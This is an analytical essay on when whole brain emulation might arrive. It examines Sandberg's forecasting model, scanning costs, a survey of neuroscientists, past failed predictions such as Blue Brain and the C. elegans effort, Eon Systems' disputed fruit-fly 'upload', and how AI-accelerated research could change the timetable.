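If one draw changes so that the emulation also has to track small molecules, *C* rises to 10²⁵ and the project needs 10¹⁷ operations per second per dollar. The curve never rises above 10¹⁵, so the hardware is never ready and this run is among the 20 percent that fail. A budget of $1 billion would not change the result, because the project would still need 10¹⁶ operations per second per dollar.

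### What the median leaves out

The 2064 median comes only from the 80 percent of runs that succeeded, so it leaves out the chance that the technology never arrives. Including that chance lowers the probability of an emulation by 2064 from 50 to 40 percent, and the probability doesn't reach 50 percent until the early 2070s.

The difference matters even more with other data. Earlier versions of Sandberg's paper used figures on computing costs collected by the economist William Nordhaus, which give an earlier median of 2059. But with these figures, 51 percent of runs never produce an emulation, so the probability of having one is only about 25 percent by 2059 and never reaches one half.

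The more pessimistic forecast has the earlier median partly because a low ceiling on computing power eliminates the runs that need the most computing, many of which would have succeeded late. Quoting "2059" without the condition attached therefore makes the more pessimistic of the two forecasts sound like the more optimistic one.

Sandberg himself warns that 20 percent is not a serious estimate of the chance that emulation is impossible. In the model, emulation fails only because computers are too slow. The model assumes that a computer can reproduce what brains do and that a scan can capture what matters. If either assumption is false, emulation will never arrive, and none of the 100,000 runs allows for that possibility. The model also ignores the cost of electricity, although in some runs an emulation would use more power than the whole world generates today.

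Sandberg describes his inputs as "the author's own guesses" and recommends treating the predictions with great caution. His model lets readers see which guess a prediction depends on most and replace it. For instance, he expected exploratory scans of small samples to give way to an industrial effort aimed at whole brains, beginning between 2014 and 2044, or in 2029 on average. Today's largest projects in mammals still aim to scan only 2 or 3 percent of a mouse brain, so it is fair to say that the industrial effort has not begun. Ruling out the years up to 2026 moves the average start to 2035 and delays the dates for scanning and neuroscience by the same six years.

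### Hanson and the price of computing

The economist Robin Hanson, who has written at length about a future economy of emulations, discussed an early version of the model on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He mainly objected to the S-shaped curve, which makes the price of computing approach a floor by about 2040 and never fall below it. Hanson could believe that prices would fall more slowly, but he found it "crazy implausible" that they would stop falling while artificial computing still cost far more than biological computing, which evolution has hardly perfected. He also objected that the model keeps the largest budget at $1 billion forever, as if the economy would stop growing.

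In a test included in the current version of the paper, Sandberg replaced the S-curves with plain exponentials, which have no floor, so every run eventually gets enough computing. The median date moved to 2115, with the middle half of the runs between 2101 and 2129.

So removing the floor makes emulation certain within the model but delays it by half a century. A single exponential has to fit the whole history of computing, and for most of that history progress was slower than it was after 2000. The S-curves could follow the recent acceleration, which is why so many of them reached the target early, before flattening out. Sandberg could have got a faster exponential by fitting recent years separately, but he points out that choosing freely where to break the data allows almost any rate of progress.

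Hanson's objection is a good one against the runs that never succeed, because brains are physical objects that already do this computing cheaply, and it is hard to see why machines should always cost much more. The objection gives less support to an early date. His point about budgets would give more, because on the trend for ordinary computers, each tenfold increase in the budget brings the hardware forward by 6.4 years. But even a trillion-dollar project would get the hardware only about two decades sooner than a billion-dollar one, and it would still have to wait for scanning and neuroscience.

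### Data as the bottleneck

In Sandberg's model, hardware was the usual cause of delay. Eleven years later, Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed the field and found that the hardware limits on simulating mammal-sized brains are now memory and the speed of the links between chips, not raw processing power. The links have improved by a factor of 1.4 every two years, compared with 3 for the chips. At these rates, a thousandfold improvement takes about 13 years for processors and 41 for the links. Schons explains that the Fudan University simulation ran so slowly mainly because its chips kept waiting for messages from one another. Forecasts based on operations per dollar, like those of 2008 and 2014, can therefore set the hardware date too early.

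But Zanichelli and colleagues consider the lack of data a more fundamental limit. To set the equations for a neuron, researchers want data on its wiring, molecules and behavior, preferably all from the same animal. Such combined datasets are extremely rare. The most ambitious so far comes from a single larval zebrafish, in which a team recorded about 70,000 neurons and then scanned the brain. According to Schons, the work has cost more than $10 million since 2019.

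Watching neurons isn't always enough either, because several different sets of equations can fit the same recording. Researchers get more information by switching a neuron on or off and seeing how others respond. A fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons, which makes roughly 20 billion ordered pairs to test. Pospisil and colleagues, whose proposal the 2025 review describes, would use the connectome to test only the pairs that are directly connected. These are about 0.01 percent of the total, or some two million. Testing that many might be feasible in a fly, but it isn't in a living person, because the technique requires genetically engineering the neurons and shining light deep inside the brain.

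Recording alone has much the same problem in humans. Zanichelli and colleagues think that complete recordings of a human brain, neuron by neuron, will never be possible. Their view counts against one of the more confident earlier forecasts. In *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the Next Half-Century* (2013), Eth, Foust and Whale asked whether emulation was plausible by 2063, and judged that in the most likely scenario people would achieve it and use it fairly cooperatively. They were most uncertain about whether the culture around emulation would become cooperative or competitive, and whether engineers could develop tiny probes that collect data throughout a living brain. A single probe in a human patient can now record about a hundred of the brain's 86 billion neurons at once.

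Emulation by 2063 would probably have to rely instead on inferring from dead tissue how the living neurons behaved. Some encouraging evidence suggests this can work. Holler and colleagues measured the strength of synapses in slices of mouse brain, examined the same tissue under an electron microscope, and found that a synapse's size reliably predicts its strength. A scan can show a synapse's size, but it is much less clear whether it can also show how the synapse will change during learning.

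In terms of the 2014 model, the bottleneck has moved from hardware towards neuroscience. The estimate therefore depends more on the part of the model with the widest spread and the least evidence, though the shift doesn't bring the date forward. A bottleneck of this kind can be overcome with little warning, and Sandberg doubted that anyone could estimate its timing by comparison with other projects. Nobody will know what kind of problem interpreting a scan is, and so which past projects resemble it, until most of the work is done.

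### Scanning a human brain, in microscope-years

Scanning is closer to ordinary engineering. A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres. Dividing it into cubes 10 nanometres wide, fine enough to follow the thinnest nerve fibres, gives 5 × 10¹⁷ cubes. The fastest electron microscopes scan with 91 beams at once and, allowing for stoppages, image up to 200 million cubes per second. One such machine would need 79 years to scan a mouse brain, so Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that twenty would need about four.

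The Wellcome Trust's 2023 estimate for a mouse connectome was similar, with twenty microscopes running for about five years. But it put the whole project, including the costly proofreading, at up to 17 years. Schons recalls that this report made brain emulation seem absurd to him. He changed his mind after a year of research, because of PATHFINDER, expansion microscopy and protein barcodes. His figures for the cost of a mouse map are not quite consistent, since the same essay gives $100 million but also puts the first map in the "low hundreds of millions".

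A human brain has a volume of about 1,200 cubic centimetres, 2,400 times that of a mouse. Scanning it at the same resolution would take

*(1.2 × 10²¹ cubes)/(2 × 10⁸ cubes per second) = 6 × 10¹² seconds*

This is about 190,000 microscope-years. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of 30,000 electron microscopes working for a decade, which assumes a slower average speed of about 130 million cubes per second. At $0.5 million to $10 million each, the machines alone would cost $15 billion to $300 billion. Only a handful of laboratories own several microscopes of the kind needed.

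Storage is a smaller problem. At two bytes per cube, the raw images would fill 2.4 zettabytes, about 15 percent of all the digital storage in the world in 2025, but existing compression methods can shrink such images 128-fold without spoiling the tracing. That would leave about 19 exabytes, which is a lot for a laboratory, but the largest technology companies could store it.

Expansion microscopy, which uses light microscopes instead of electron microscopes, could greatly change these numbers. In the best demonstration so far, imaging a thousandth of a cubic millimetre took 6.5 hours. At that speed a human brain would take about 890,000 microscope-years, far more than with electron microscopes. But that demonstration used an ordinary laboratory microscope. Another light microscope collects data 56 times faster and costs $175,000 to $250,000, though its images are too coarse for tracing every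 neuron. A microscope with that speed and the finer resolution would need about 16,000 years to image a human brain. Sixteen hundred microscopes could finish in a decade, at a cost of at most $400 million, excluding staff and tissue processing.

Depending on whether that combination works, the equipment for a human scan costs from a few hundred million dollars to a few hundred billion. Sandberg allowed about ten years for scanning, which still looks reasonable once a government or a very rich company decides to pay, but we can't calculate when one will. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health began a $150 million programme to develop tools for mapping brains and to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028. By early 2025 changes in the agency's priorities seem to have affected one of the programme's main projects, whose researchers have apparently carried on without the agency's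 money.

### A first emulation by the late 2040s

Schons gives the most detailed recent timetable. He thinks that within three to eight years, for about $100 million, researchers could build a well-tested emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's or a young fish's. If that succeeds, a convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion. The first human emulation would then come in the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars.

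Schons calls these figures optimistic, and his margins of error are wide. The mouse could easily take ten more years and cost ten times as much. For humans, a possible delay of 20 to 50 years extends the range to the end of the century. Sandberg's median lies near the early end of the delayed range, although he used a quite different method. He combined rough probability distributions, while Schons drew on conversations with dozens of experts and on the trends in his own report. But both had to guess how long it will take to understand neurons well enough.

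Schons's budget of "tens of billions" is somewhat doubtful, because the whole emulation cannot cost less than the map it depends on, and he prices that map at about $100 billion with current equipment. He must therefore be assuming that scanning will become several times cheaper by the 2040s. The light microscopes make that quite possible, but it is one more condition that has to be met.

Schons's date is also only for a generic emulation. He doesn't forecast when a particular person could be copied, which he places a step further up "the speculation ladder". People who cite the late 2040s as the date of uploading are therefore citing the date of something easier. That date is relevant to how we should treat an emulation that might suffer, but it is too early by an unknown amount for questions about survival, inheritance or consent to one's own upload.

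### If the molecules matter

All these timetables assume that an emulation can leave out most of the brain's chemistry. The physicist Richard Jones thinks it can't. In his Soft Machines essay, he argues that the basic unit of information processing in living things is the molecule. Single cells used networks of molecules to sense and respond to their surroundings long before nerves existed. Neurons inherited this machinery and still use it. A true simulation of a brain would therefore have to work at the scale of molecules, which Jones considers beyond any foreseeable advance in computing.

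If he is right, the hardware date moves the furthest. Tracking every molecule takes 10⁴³ operations per second by Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate, and on the trend for ordinary computers, even a billion dollars would not buy that much computing power until about 2182. In the 2014 model, an emulation is unlikely ever to be feasible if it needs much more detail than the level of proteins. Direct simulations of molecules typically cover billionths of a second, or a few millionths on the best machines, while processes that matter in a neuron can last whole seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it unrealistic at present to emulate even one neuron this way.

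Scanning would also take longer. Electron microscopes show the shapes of cells but very little about which molecules they contain. Light microscopes can show particular proteins after staining, and researchers have mapped slightly more than twenty in one piece of mouse brain by repeatedly staining and imaging it. If each of twenty proteins required its own pass, the 16,000 microscope-years for a human brain would become 320,000. Those scans would still locate only twenty of the thousands of kinds of protein in a cell.

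The neuroscience date, however, might move closer. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that a coarse model requires more understanding than a fine one. Researchers who replace a synapse with a single equation have to know which equation to use, but they can simulate all its molecules using basic physics and chemistry. So more computing can in principle make up for missing neuroscience. At the molecular level this helps little, because the computing required is so far from being available.

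Jones's evolutionary argument shows that molecules process information, but not that a model has to follow each one. An emulator for an old games console ignores the electrons moving through the console's chips, because the chips' designers made sure that only the ones and zeros matter. Nobody designed the brain, so it might not have a level below which the details can be ignored. Sandberg and Bostrom give turbulence as an example of a system without such a level, because small eddies keep changing the large ones. But heat constantly jostles the brain's molecules at random, and people still keep their memories and characters, so whatever preserves a person must be fairly robust to the molecules' exact positions. That is a reason to expect that a model of the brain can leave out some of the molecular detail.

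There is better evidence for the less extreme claim that wiring and electrical activity are not enough. Neurons also release neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that spread through the surrounding tissue and act for longer than ordinary synaptic signals. Worms bred without particular neuropeptides show many behavioural defects. Chemists have found between 500 and 850 different peptides in the mouse brain, but researchers can observe only a few of them in a living animal. To include them, a model would have to track chemical concentrations, which belong one or two levels of detail below electrical activity. This would delay the hardware date for a billion-dollar machine from 2049 to 2068 or 2074, which is 19 or 25 years, compared with 133 years for tracking every molecule.

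Experiments can settle at least part of this dispute. Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to collect as much detail as possible about a worm, a fish and a fly, build models with and without each kind of detail, and see which omissions make the model behave differently from the animal. If Schons's timetable for small brains holds, the first useful answers could come by the early 2030s. A simulated fly that learned and courted correctly without any model of its proteins would be strong evidence against Jones's view, though it would not prove that human memory can be reproduced without modeling proteins.

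## Expert forecasts and how earlier predictions turned out

Sandberg and Schons both had to guess how long it will take to understand neurons well enough. Many informed guesses may be better than one, and Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed several hundred neuroscientists for *What are memories made of?* They mainly asked how brains store long-term memories, but they also asked when the first emulations would exist.

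### A survey of 312 neuroscientists

They emailed two groups between August and October 2024. Researchers in the first group had published work on engrams, the physical traces that memories leave in the brain. They were offered $75, and 33 of the 273 reached replied. Those in the second group had presented work at COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. They were offered $20, and 279 of 3,830 replied. Overall, about one in thirteen took part, and only 230 of the 312 participants answered every mandatory question. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so enthusiasts for uploading had no special reason to reply.

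The key question was "by which year there will have existed a whole brain emulation" for each of three species, the roundworm *C. elegans*, the mouse and the human. A single emulated member of a species would count. Respondents gave the years by which they were 10, 50 and 90 percent confident that this would have happened. The medians were:

| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
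|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The survey defined an emulation much as Sandberg and Bostrom did, but also required its behaviour to be indistinguishable from that of the particular brain it copies. The last row is therefore closer to a forecast of uploading than Schons's date of the late 2040s, which is for a generic emulation.

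Respondents had to round each answer to one of eleven years or choose "Never". The years ran from 2025 to 2095 in steps of ten, then jumped to 2125, 2150 and 2200. The median of 2125 for a human emulation could therefore stand for any date from about 2110 to 2137. An answer of 2200 is even less precise because it also covered much later dates, such as 2500.

For human emulation, 10.3 percent of respondents chose "Never" for the 10 percent date, which amounts to giving it less than a 10 percent chance of ever happening. The article doesn't report how many chose "Never" for the 50 or 90 percent dates, where it would have been a less extreme answer and presumably a more common one. If the medians count "Never" as the latest possible answer, at least half of the respondents were 90 percent confident of a human emulation by about 2200. If the medians leave it out, they cover only respondents who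 gave a date, and opinion as a whole is more pessimistic than the table suggests.

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also asked whether uploading from a preserved brain could work in theory. Respondents imagined that scientists had fixed an animal's brain with chemicals under ideal conditions and then cooled it for indefinite storage. The scientists had a detailed map of the brain's structure, but they had recorded living neurons only in other animals of the same species. Respondents gave a median probability of 40 percent that the scientists could build an emulation with the original animal's long-term memories. The median rose to 62 percent if the scientists had also recorded that animal's neurons while it was alive.

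The respondents disagreed more than these medians suggest. On the easier question of whether the preserved brain would retain enough information to decode at least some memories, the median was 41 percent, but answers clustered around 10 and 75 percent. The median was 30 percent among the engram researchers and 50 percent in the conference group, though there were so few engram researchers that the difference could be due to chance.

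The 62 percent is also hard to reconcile with the dates. Someone who is 90 percent confident that a human emulation will exist by 2200 should be at least as confident that one is possible in theory. A complete map plus recordings from the same brain is about the best data anyone could hope for, yet the median respondent thought it might well not be enough. Some respondents may have had a different method in mind, but it seems likely that many answered the question about dates as if they already knew that emulation was possible. If so, the dates again understate the chance that it never arrives.

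### The survey's authors and its limits

All three authors have an interest in brain preservation. Zeleznikow-Johnston wrote a book subtitled *How and Why We Should Abolish Death*, as Gizmodo pointed out. The three disclose in their preprint that Kendziorra runs Tomorrow Biostasis, a company that preserves people after legal death, and that McKenzie works for a non-profit that preserves brains. A grant from CryoDAO, an association whose board includes Kendziorra, funded the research.

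These interests matter mainly for the 40 percent figure. A company that preserves brains benefits if neuroscientists think preserved brains keep their memories. The respondents also judged an ideal procedure, which may be hard to achieve outside a laboratory. The dates matter less to such a company because its customers can wait, and a date as distant as 2125 does little to attract them.

A bigger limitation is that neuroscientists have no record of forecasting this kind of thing well. Many respondents may never have discussed the subject with colleagues. Opinion was split on whether preserved brains keep memories, yet respondents on each side strongly tended to expect other neuroscientists to agree with them. Respondents who rated themselves as experts on memory, preservation or neural modelling gave answers about preserved brains that were not clearly different from everyone else's.

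The respondents also answered before the most recent advances in AI, and the question about dates didn't specify how much help from AI to assume. Some may have imagined a century of work by human neuroscientists, and others much faster research with AI's help.

The survey is decent evidence that neuroscientists who work on memory and computation mostly expect human emulation after this century, but weaker evidence that they are right. It is also little reason to drop the subject, because the median respondent gave a 10 percent chance of human emulation by 2075. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues conclude that people need to understand the technology's prospects and pitfalls in the decades before it might become available.

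### Other forecasts

No earlier poll shows whether neuroscientists' expectations are changing. Participants in the 2007 workshop behind Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap voted informally on how much detail an emulation would need, but not on when one would arrive.

Amateur forecasters expect emulation sooner. Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) is an open question on a website where volunteers make and update predictions. In October 2025 the median forecast was November 2073, about half a century before the neuroscientists' median. The site displayed a range from 2042 to 2207, which usually marks the middle half of the crowd's probability. Metaculus scores its forecasters, which helps keep their short-range predictions careful but can't do much for a question that the site may not settle until 2300.

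In *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016), Metaculus forecasters gave a 1 percent chance that the first human-level digital intelligence would be an emulated brain. On a 2024 question by the user will_aldred, they gave a 1 percent chance that anyone would have uploaded a human by five years after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do).

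In late 2025, the prediction market *Will a successful human brain uploading technology be developed* gave a 10 percent chance of uploading before 2040. Its rules require the upload to keep the person's memory and personality. The neuroscientists' date for a 10 percent chance was 35 years later. But the market uses play money, and so few people had traded in it that one enthusiast could move the price.

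People who work on emulation disagree at least as much. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) brought thirty researchers to Oxfordshire. One of them, Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome, discussed the possibility of uploading a human within five years. He thought a team could scan a brain, including every synapse, in a year for less than $100 million. Even by the most optimistic estimate based on today's light microscopes, the equipment for a ten-year scan would cost several times that. Hanson told the same workshop that an age of emulations could begin in the next century.

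The six researchers whom the McGovern Institute interviewed in 2026 gave no dates for uploading a human mind. The neuroscientist Ila Fiete thinks transferring consciousness could be possible. Her colleague Alan Jasanoff finds it hard to imagine how, given present knowledge, but adds "never say never". Jeffrey Brown, a doctoral student who maps brains, gives a good reason for not naming a year: researchers don't agree on what a good enough model would be. Some think recordings of neural activity would be enough, while others insist on biophysical accuracy. The institute does report that researchers expect to need another 10 to 15 years to produce a wiring diagram of the mouse brain.

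### Markram's ten years

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss university EPFL, founded the Blue Brain Project in 2005 to build detailed digital models of brain tissue, beginning with rats. In 2009 he told a TED conference in Oxford that scientists could build a simulated human brain within ten years. In 2013 the European Union made his Human Brain Project one of its flagship research programmes, with a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years.

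Blue Brain published its best-known result in 2015, a simulation of about 31,000 neurons in roughly a third of a cubic millimetre of a young rat's brain. A human brain has almost three million times as many neurons. In 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists had signed an open letter criticising the Human Brain Project's narrow aims and its management. After mediation, the project changed its leadership and shifted its focus to shared databases and computing tools for neuroscience. It ended in 2023, having spent about €600 million, without producing the simulation of a human brain that Markram had promised. Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024.

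A reviewer of *The digital sphinx*, a 2026 paper on simulated animals, regards Blue Brain as a failure and a lesson for the field. The reviewer doubts that adding detail to a model necessarily leads to deeper insight, or that a catalogue of measurements from static tissue will produce a working simulation.

Europe's ten-year, €600 million project gave up its aim of emulating a human brain early on, partly because of quarrels over money and management, so its outcome doesn't show that emulation couldn't be done. But a forecast should allow for such problems. Large projects often lose their leaders, their funding or their original purpose, and Markram's ten-year forecast didn't allow for any of these.

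Markram's promise also looks less far-fetched if a simulated brain only needs the right number of neurons. Fudan University's model reached 86 billion in 2024, five years after his deadline, but the connections between them were largely guesswork. Faster computers could simulate enough neurons, but they wouldn't provide the missing information about how real neurons connect and behave.

### Forty years with the worm's wiring diagram

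Emulating the worm *C. elegans* is still an open problem, forty years after scientists published its connectome. Size doesn't explain the delay, because the worm has only 302 neurons. In 2011 the computer scientist David Dalrymple was starting a project to emulate it and expected to finish in two or three years. He wrote that he would be extremely surprised if the problem was still open in 2020.

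Part of the trouble is that the diagram shows where the synapses are but not whether each one excites or inhibits the receiving neuron. A reviewer of *The digital sphinx* describes it as "unsigned" for this reason. A modeller who gets this wrong for an important connection may turn a signal to move into a signal to stop. The diagram also doesn't show how each neuron turns its inputs into outputs.

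The synapses may not carry most of the relevant signals. At the 2023 workshop, Barry Bentley described recordings from across the worm's nervous system. Among pairs of neurons whose activity rose and fell together, only about 1 percent had a synapse between them, according to the Foresight Institute. Bentley thinks chemicals released by one neuron often act on others that it never touches. Most of the worm's receptors for such chemicals are on cells that have no synapse with the cells that release the chemicals. The 1 percent figure probably overstates how much signaling bypasses synapses, because two neurons can also be active together when a third neuron drives both or a chain of synapses links them. But someone working only from the wiring diagram would miss any influence that doesn't pass through a synapse.

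Davy Deng, a doctoral student at MIT, concludes that a wiring diagram alone doesn't contain enough information to simulate a brain. He told the McGovern Institute that he wants to add the chemical signature of every connection and images of the whole animal's activity as it behaves.

The worm's case shows that an emulation can remain out of reach long after the connectome is mapped, so a date for a human connectome is a poor substitute for a date for a human upload. But the delay arose partly because, for most of those forty years, researchers couldn't record many of the worm's neurons at once and few people worked on emulating it. Researchers working from the fly's connectome start from a better position, because software can now infer from the images which neurotransmitter a neuron releases, and so whether its synapses probably excite or inhibit other neurons.

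The worm will also provide an early test of the forecasters. The median neuroscientist expects it to be emulated in about 2045, 59 years after its connectome was mapped, and gives only a 10 percent chance of this happening by 2035. Zanichelli and colleagues are more hopeful, and think it increasingly plausible that researchers could faithfully capture brains of under a million neurons, "potentially within the decade", for a few hundred million dollars at most.

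### The fly of March 2026

For a few days in March 2026, efforts to upload a fly seemed to have overtaken efforts to upload the worm. After Wissner-Gross posted Eon Systems' video, the company's chief executive, Andregg (2026), went further in an 8 March post, *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*. Andregg called the virtual fly "a real uploaded animal" and credited it with 91 percent "behavior accuracy".

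Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained how it worked. The company had joined together models that other researchers had already published, and the combined system ran in a loop:

1. Something happens in the virtual world, such as dust landing on the fly's antennae or a leg touching sugar, and the software activates the corresponding sensory neurons in the brain model.
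2. The brain model, which Philip Shiu and colleagues had published in 2024, calculates the next 15 milliseconds of activity.
3. The software reads a few descending neurons, which in a real fly carry signals from the brain towards the body, and translates their activity into commands such as walking forward, turning, grooming or feeding.
4. A model of the fly's body with 87 joints carries out the command, which changes what the fly senses next.

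Separate controllers, not the brain model, compute the leg movements, and researchers had trained them beforehand to imitate the movements of real flies. Eon used only a handful of the more than 1,000 descending neurons in a real fly, and its engineers manually set how strongly each one affects the body. The video also shows activity in the fly's visual system, but the company acknowledges that this is "decorative" and has little influence on the fly's behavior.

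*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that about 15,000 neurons in a real fly's nerve cord, its equivalent of a spinal cord, turn the brain's commands into steps. Eon's system simulates none of them. The video would look much the same if one replaced the connectome with a short script that makes the fly groom when it is dusty, eat when it finds sugar, and otherwise walk forward.

Kenneth Hayworth, the president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, was one of Eon's advisers. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, he had told the company not to announce that it had uploaded a fly unless it had very good evidence. Hanson, who also advises Eon, reposted Hayworth's comment. In a longer public statement, Hayworth called the video misleading and put a true fly upload years to decades away. He expected human uploading to take many decades, perhaps centuries. He has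 long argued that people should be able to preserve their brains for later uploading, so his doubts are unlikely to come from dislike of the idea.

Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objects that Eon judged its model by the fly's behavior and not by what happened inside the brain. The foundation, which promotes brain emulation, would want to know whether the model has the same internal compass as a living fly and whether it carries an individual fly's memories, since a model that fails such tests is at best a model of a generic fly.

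The neuroscientist Bing Wen Brunton and her team showed that a virtual fly's ability to walk is little evidence that a fly's brain has been accurately simulated. They connected a simulation of a worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly body through an artificial neural network, which learned by trial and error which signals to send to the legs, and the fly walked. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes another neuroscientist, Srinivas Turaga, who suspects that any random network connected to the body in this way might do the same.

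Brunton's experiment also has gaps. One reviewer complained that the team hadn't tried a random network. Another noted that worms crawl rhythmically, so the worm's circuits might have supplied a rhythm that was useful for walking. The experiment also doesn't exactly copy Eon's method, since Eon reports choosing the links between brain and body by hand. It is still a good argument against treating lifelike movement as evidence of an accurate brain, but it doesn't show that the fly's wiring is useless. Researchers had used Shiu's brain model to identify neurons involved in feeding and grooming before anyone attached it to a body, and that is better evidence than the video.

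Eon concedes most of this in its technical post. It lists hunger, learning, hormones and many properties of real neurons among the things largely missing, and warns against reading the results as proof that structure alone can reproduce all of a fly's behaviour. The post doesn't explain the 91 percent. Andregg had already written that the fly can't form long-term memories. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that it was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

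Andregg argues in defence that uploading comes in degrees. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* replies that, by that standard, Shiu's 2024 model was already a partial upload, and so is every other model that uses data on how neurons connect. The word "upload" would then no longer help anyone judge how far away uploading is.

Eon also plans to emulate a mouse brain by early 2028, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. A mouse brain has 70 million neurons, about 500 times as many as a fly's. Researchers in the US government's programme hope to have scanned about a thirtieth of a mouse brain in 2028. Unless someone maps the rest far sooner than expected, Eon will have to guess most of the wiring, as the Fudan team did, and the result will be a simulation rather than an emulation.

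Fly research is progressing faster. The connectome behind Eon's demonstration covers only a female fly's brain. In late 2025 a team led by the Janelia Research Campus released a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, with about 166,000 neurons across the brain and nerve cord. Modellers can use it to trace a command within a single animal, from the brain to the neurons that drive the leg muscles. They could then replace some of the ready-made controllers with real circuits, though they would still lack measurements of how most of those neurons behave.

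### Predictions that were too slow

This comparison is unfair to the optimists, although the cases all suggest that people expect emulation too soon. Nobody has yet emulated any animal's brain, so every prediction whose date has passed was too early. Nobody can show that a prediction was too late until someone succeeds. A sceptic who said in 1990 that a worm emulation would take 200 years may turn out to be badly wrong, but no evidence available today could show it.

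The predictions that proved too slow were about smaller goals that people have already reached. Sceptics doubted the Human Genome Project at its halfway point, and anyone who expected spelling devices to improve at a constant rate also underestimated progress. In connectomics, PATHFINDER made the Wellcome Trust's estimate for proofreading a mouse brain look far too high within two years of its publication.

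The last example also shows that a surprise in one part of the work can leave the expected finish date almost unchanged, because a team with much better software may still lack microscopes, money and staff. The Wellcome Trust allowed up to 17 years for a mouse connectome, which would mean 2040. Schons now thinks five years would be enough, but the estimate that the McGovern Institute reported in 2026, after PATHFINDER, was still 10 to 15 years, or 2036 to 2041.

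The predictions that underestimated progress were about tools, or about amounts that researchers could count, such as letters of DNA, words per minute or hours of proofreading. Markram and Dalrymple instead predicted a complete working model, which requires many tools at once and knowledge that nobody has yet learned to measure.

### How far to widen a forecast

Markram and Dalrymple give a rough idea of how much to correct the dates of people who are trying to build emulations. Markram allowed ten years, and after 17 there is still no faithful simulation of a human brain, so his estimate was too short by a factor of at least 1.7. Dalrymple allowed at most three years for the worm and has been waiting for 15, a factor of at least five. Schons's late 2040s are about 22 years away. Stretching that wait by the same two factors gives:

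*2026 + 1.7 × 22 ≈ 2063* and *2026 + 5 × 22 = 2136*

Two cases are far too few for a reliable correction, and both are well known partly because they failed. Schons is also more cautious than either man was, since he allows for decades of delay. On the other hand, both factors are still growing. The corrected dates cover much the same period as forecasts made in other ways, from Sandberg's 2064 and Metaculus's 2073 to the neuroscientists' 2125, which is somewhat reassuring.

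The record of earlier predictions therefore justifies moving builders' forecasts several decades later and extending the range much further at the late end than at the early end. The range should run past 2200 and include a real chance that uploading never happens. The neuroscientists' dates need less correction because they already span 125 years, and no one knows whether neuroscientists tend to be too optimistic or too pessimistic about such things.

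The early end of the forecast range should move less, because tools have sometimes improved much faster than informed people expected. A forecast that ruled out the 2050s would ignore that. Premise 1 of the too-far-off argument is probably true, since even most of the optimists expect to wait for decades, but it isn't certain. The neuroscientists' 10 percent date of 2075 is within the expected lifetime of most children now at school. These corrections also come from cases in which people did most of the research, so the record would be a poorer guide if AI took over much of that work.

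## How advanced AI could change the timetable

Few people work on brain emulation, and most forecasts of when it will arrive are guesses about how long human researchers will need. If AI could do this research as well as the best of them, brain emulation might arrive much sooner than forecast. *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, describes a future AI that could run as millions of copies, each thinking 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. A field with that many researchers would be very different from the one forecasters have extrapolated from.

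AI has already begun to speed up AI research. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes a three-month investigation inside Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR concluded that Anthropic was progressing on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because it used AI to do research. Mathematics has changed even more. In 2026 AI took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which mathematicians had regarded as among the hardest in their subject.

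Patel expects AI research to change in the same way as mathematics because both reward persistence and the ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields. Neuroscience does too, but its results come more slowly. A computer can check a proof in minutes, while a neuroscientist needs a month to observe how a synapse changes over that time.

### Work that AI could take over

Tracing neurons through a scan is the easiest job to hand over to AI, since it is done entirely on computers. In the cubic millimetre of human brain that researchers have imaged, experts spent more than 3.5 hours correcting the software's tracing of each neuron they checked. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours, or a year's work for about 150 million people. Even with PATHFINDER's 80-fold saving, the job would take almost two million people a year. AI that traced neurons as well as an expert would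 replace this labour with computing, which would probably cost little compared with the microscopes.

AI could also choose which experiments to run, analyse the recordings, write the equations for each type of neuron and design better equipment. The field has too few people to do these tasks today.

AI is less likely to produce a new way of scanning, such as reading a living brain from outside instead of slicing it. MRI shows details of about a tenth of a millimetre at best, which is thousands of times too coarse to show a synapse, and light microscopes can image only about a millimetre deep into living brain tissue. A scanner would also have to get petabytes of information out through the skull without overheating the brain. AI might find a method that nobody has thought of, but greater intelligence would not remove these physical obstacles.

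### Work that takes its own time

Amodei compares intelligence to the pilots in an air force, who are of little use without planes. In biology, what intelligence can achieve is limited mostly by a lack of data and time. Cells and animals live at a fixed speed, and scientists often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next.

To scan a human brain with expansion microscopy, technicians or robots would have to preserve it and cut it into about 1.2 million blocks of a cubic millimetre each. They would set each block in gel, treat it to make it stretchable, swell it in water, repeat the process to swell it further, and stain it. The handling takes about an hour and a half per block, so a thousand people would need a year to handle them all. More robots would speed up the handling, but the chemistry would still take several weeks, because the preservative has to spread through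 the whole brain and each block then spends well over a day soaking and setting.

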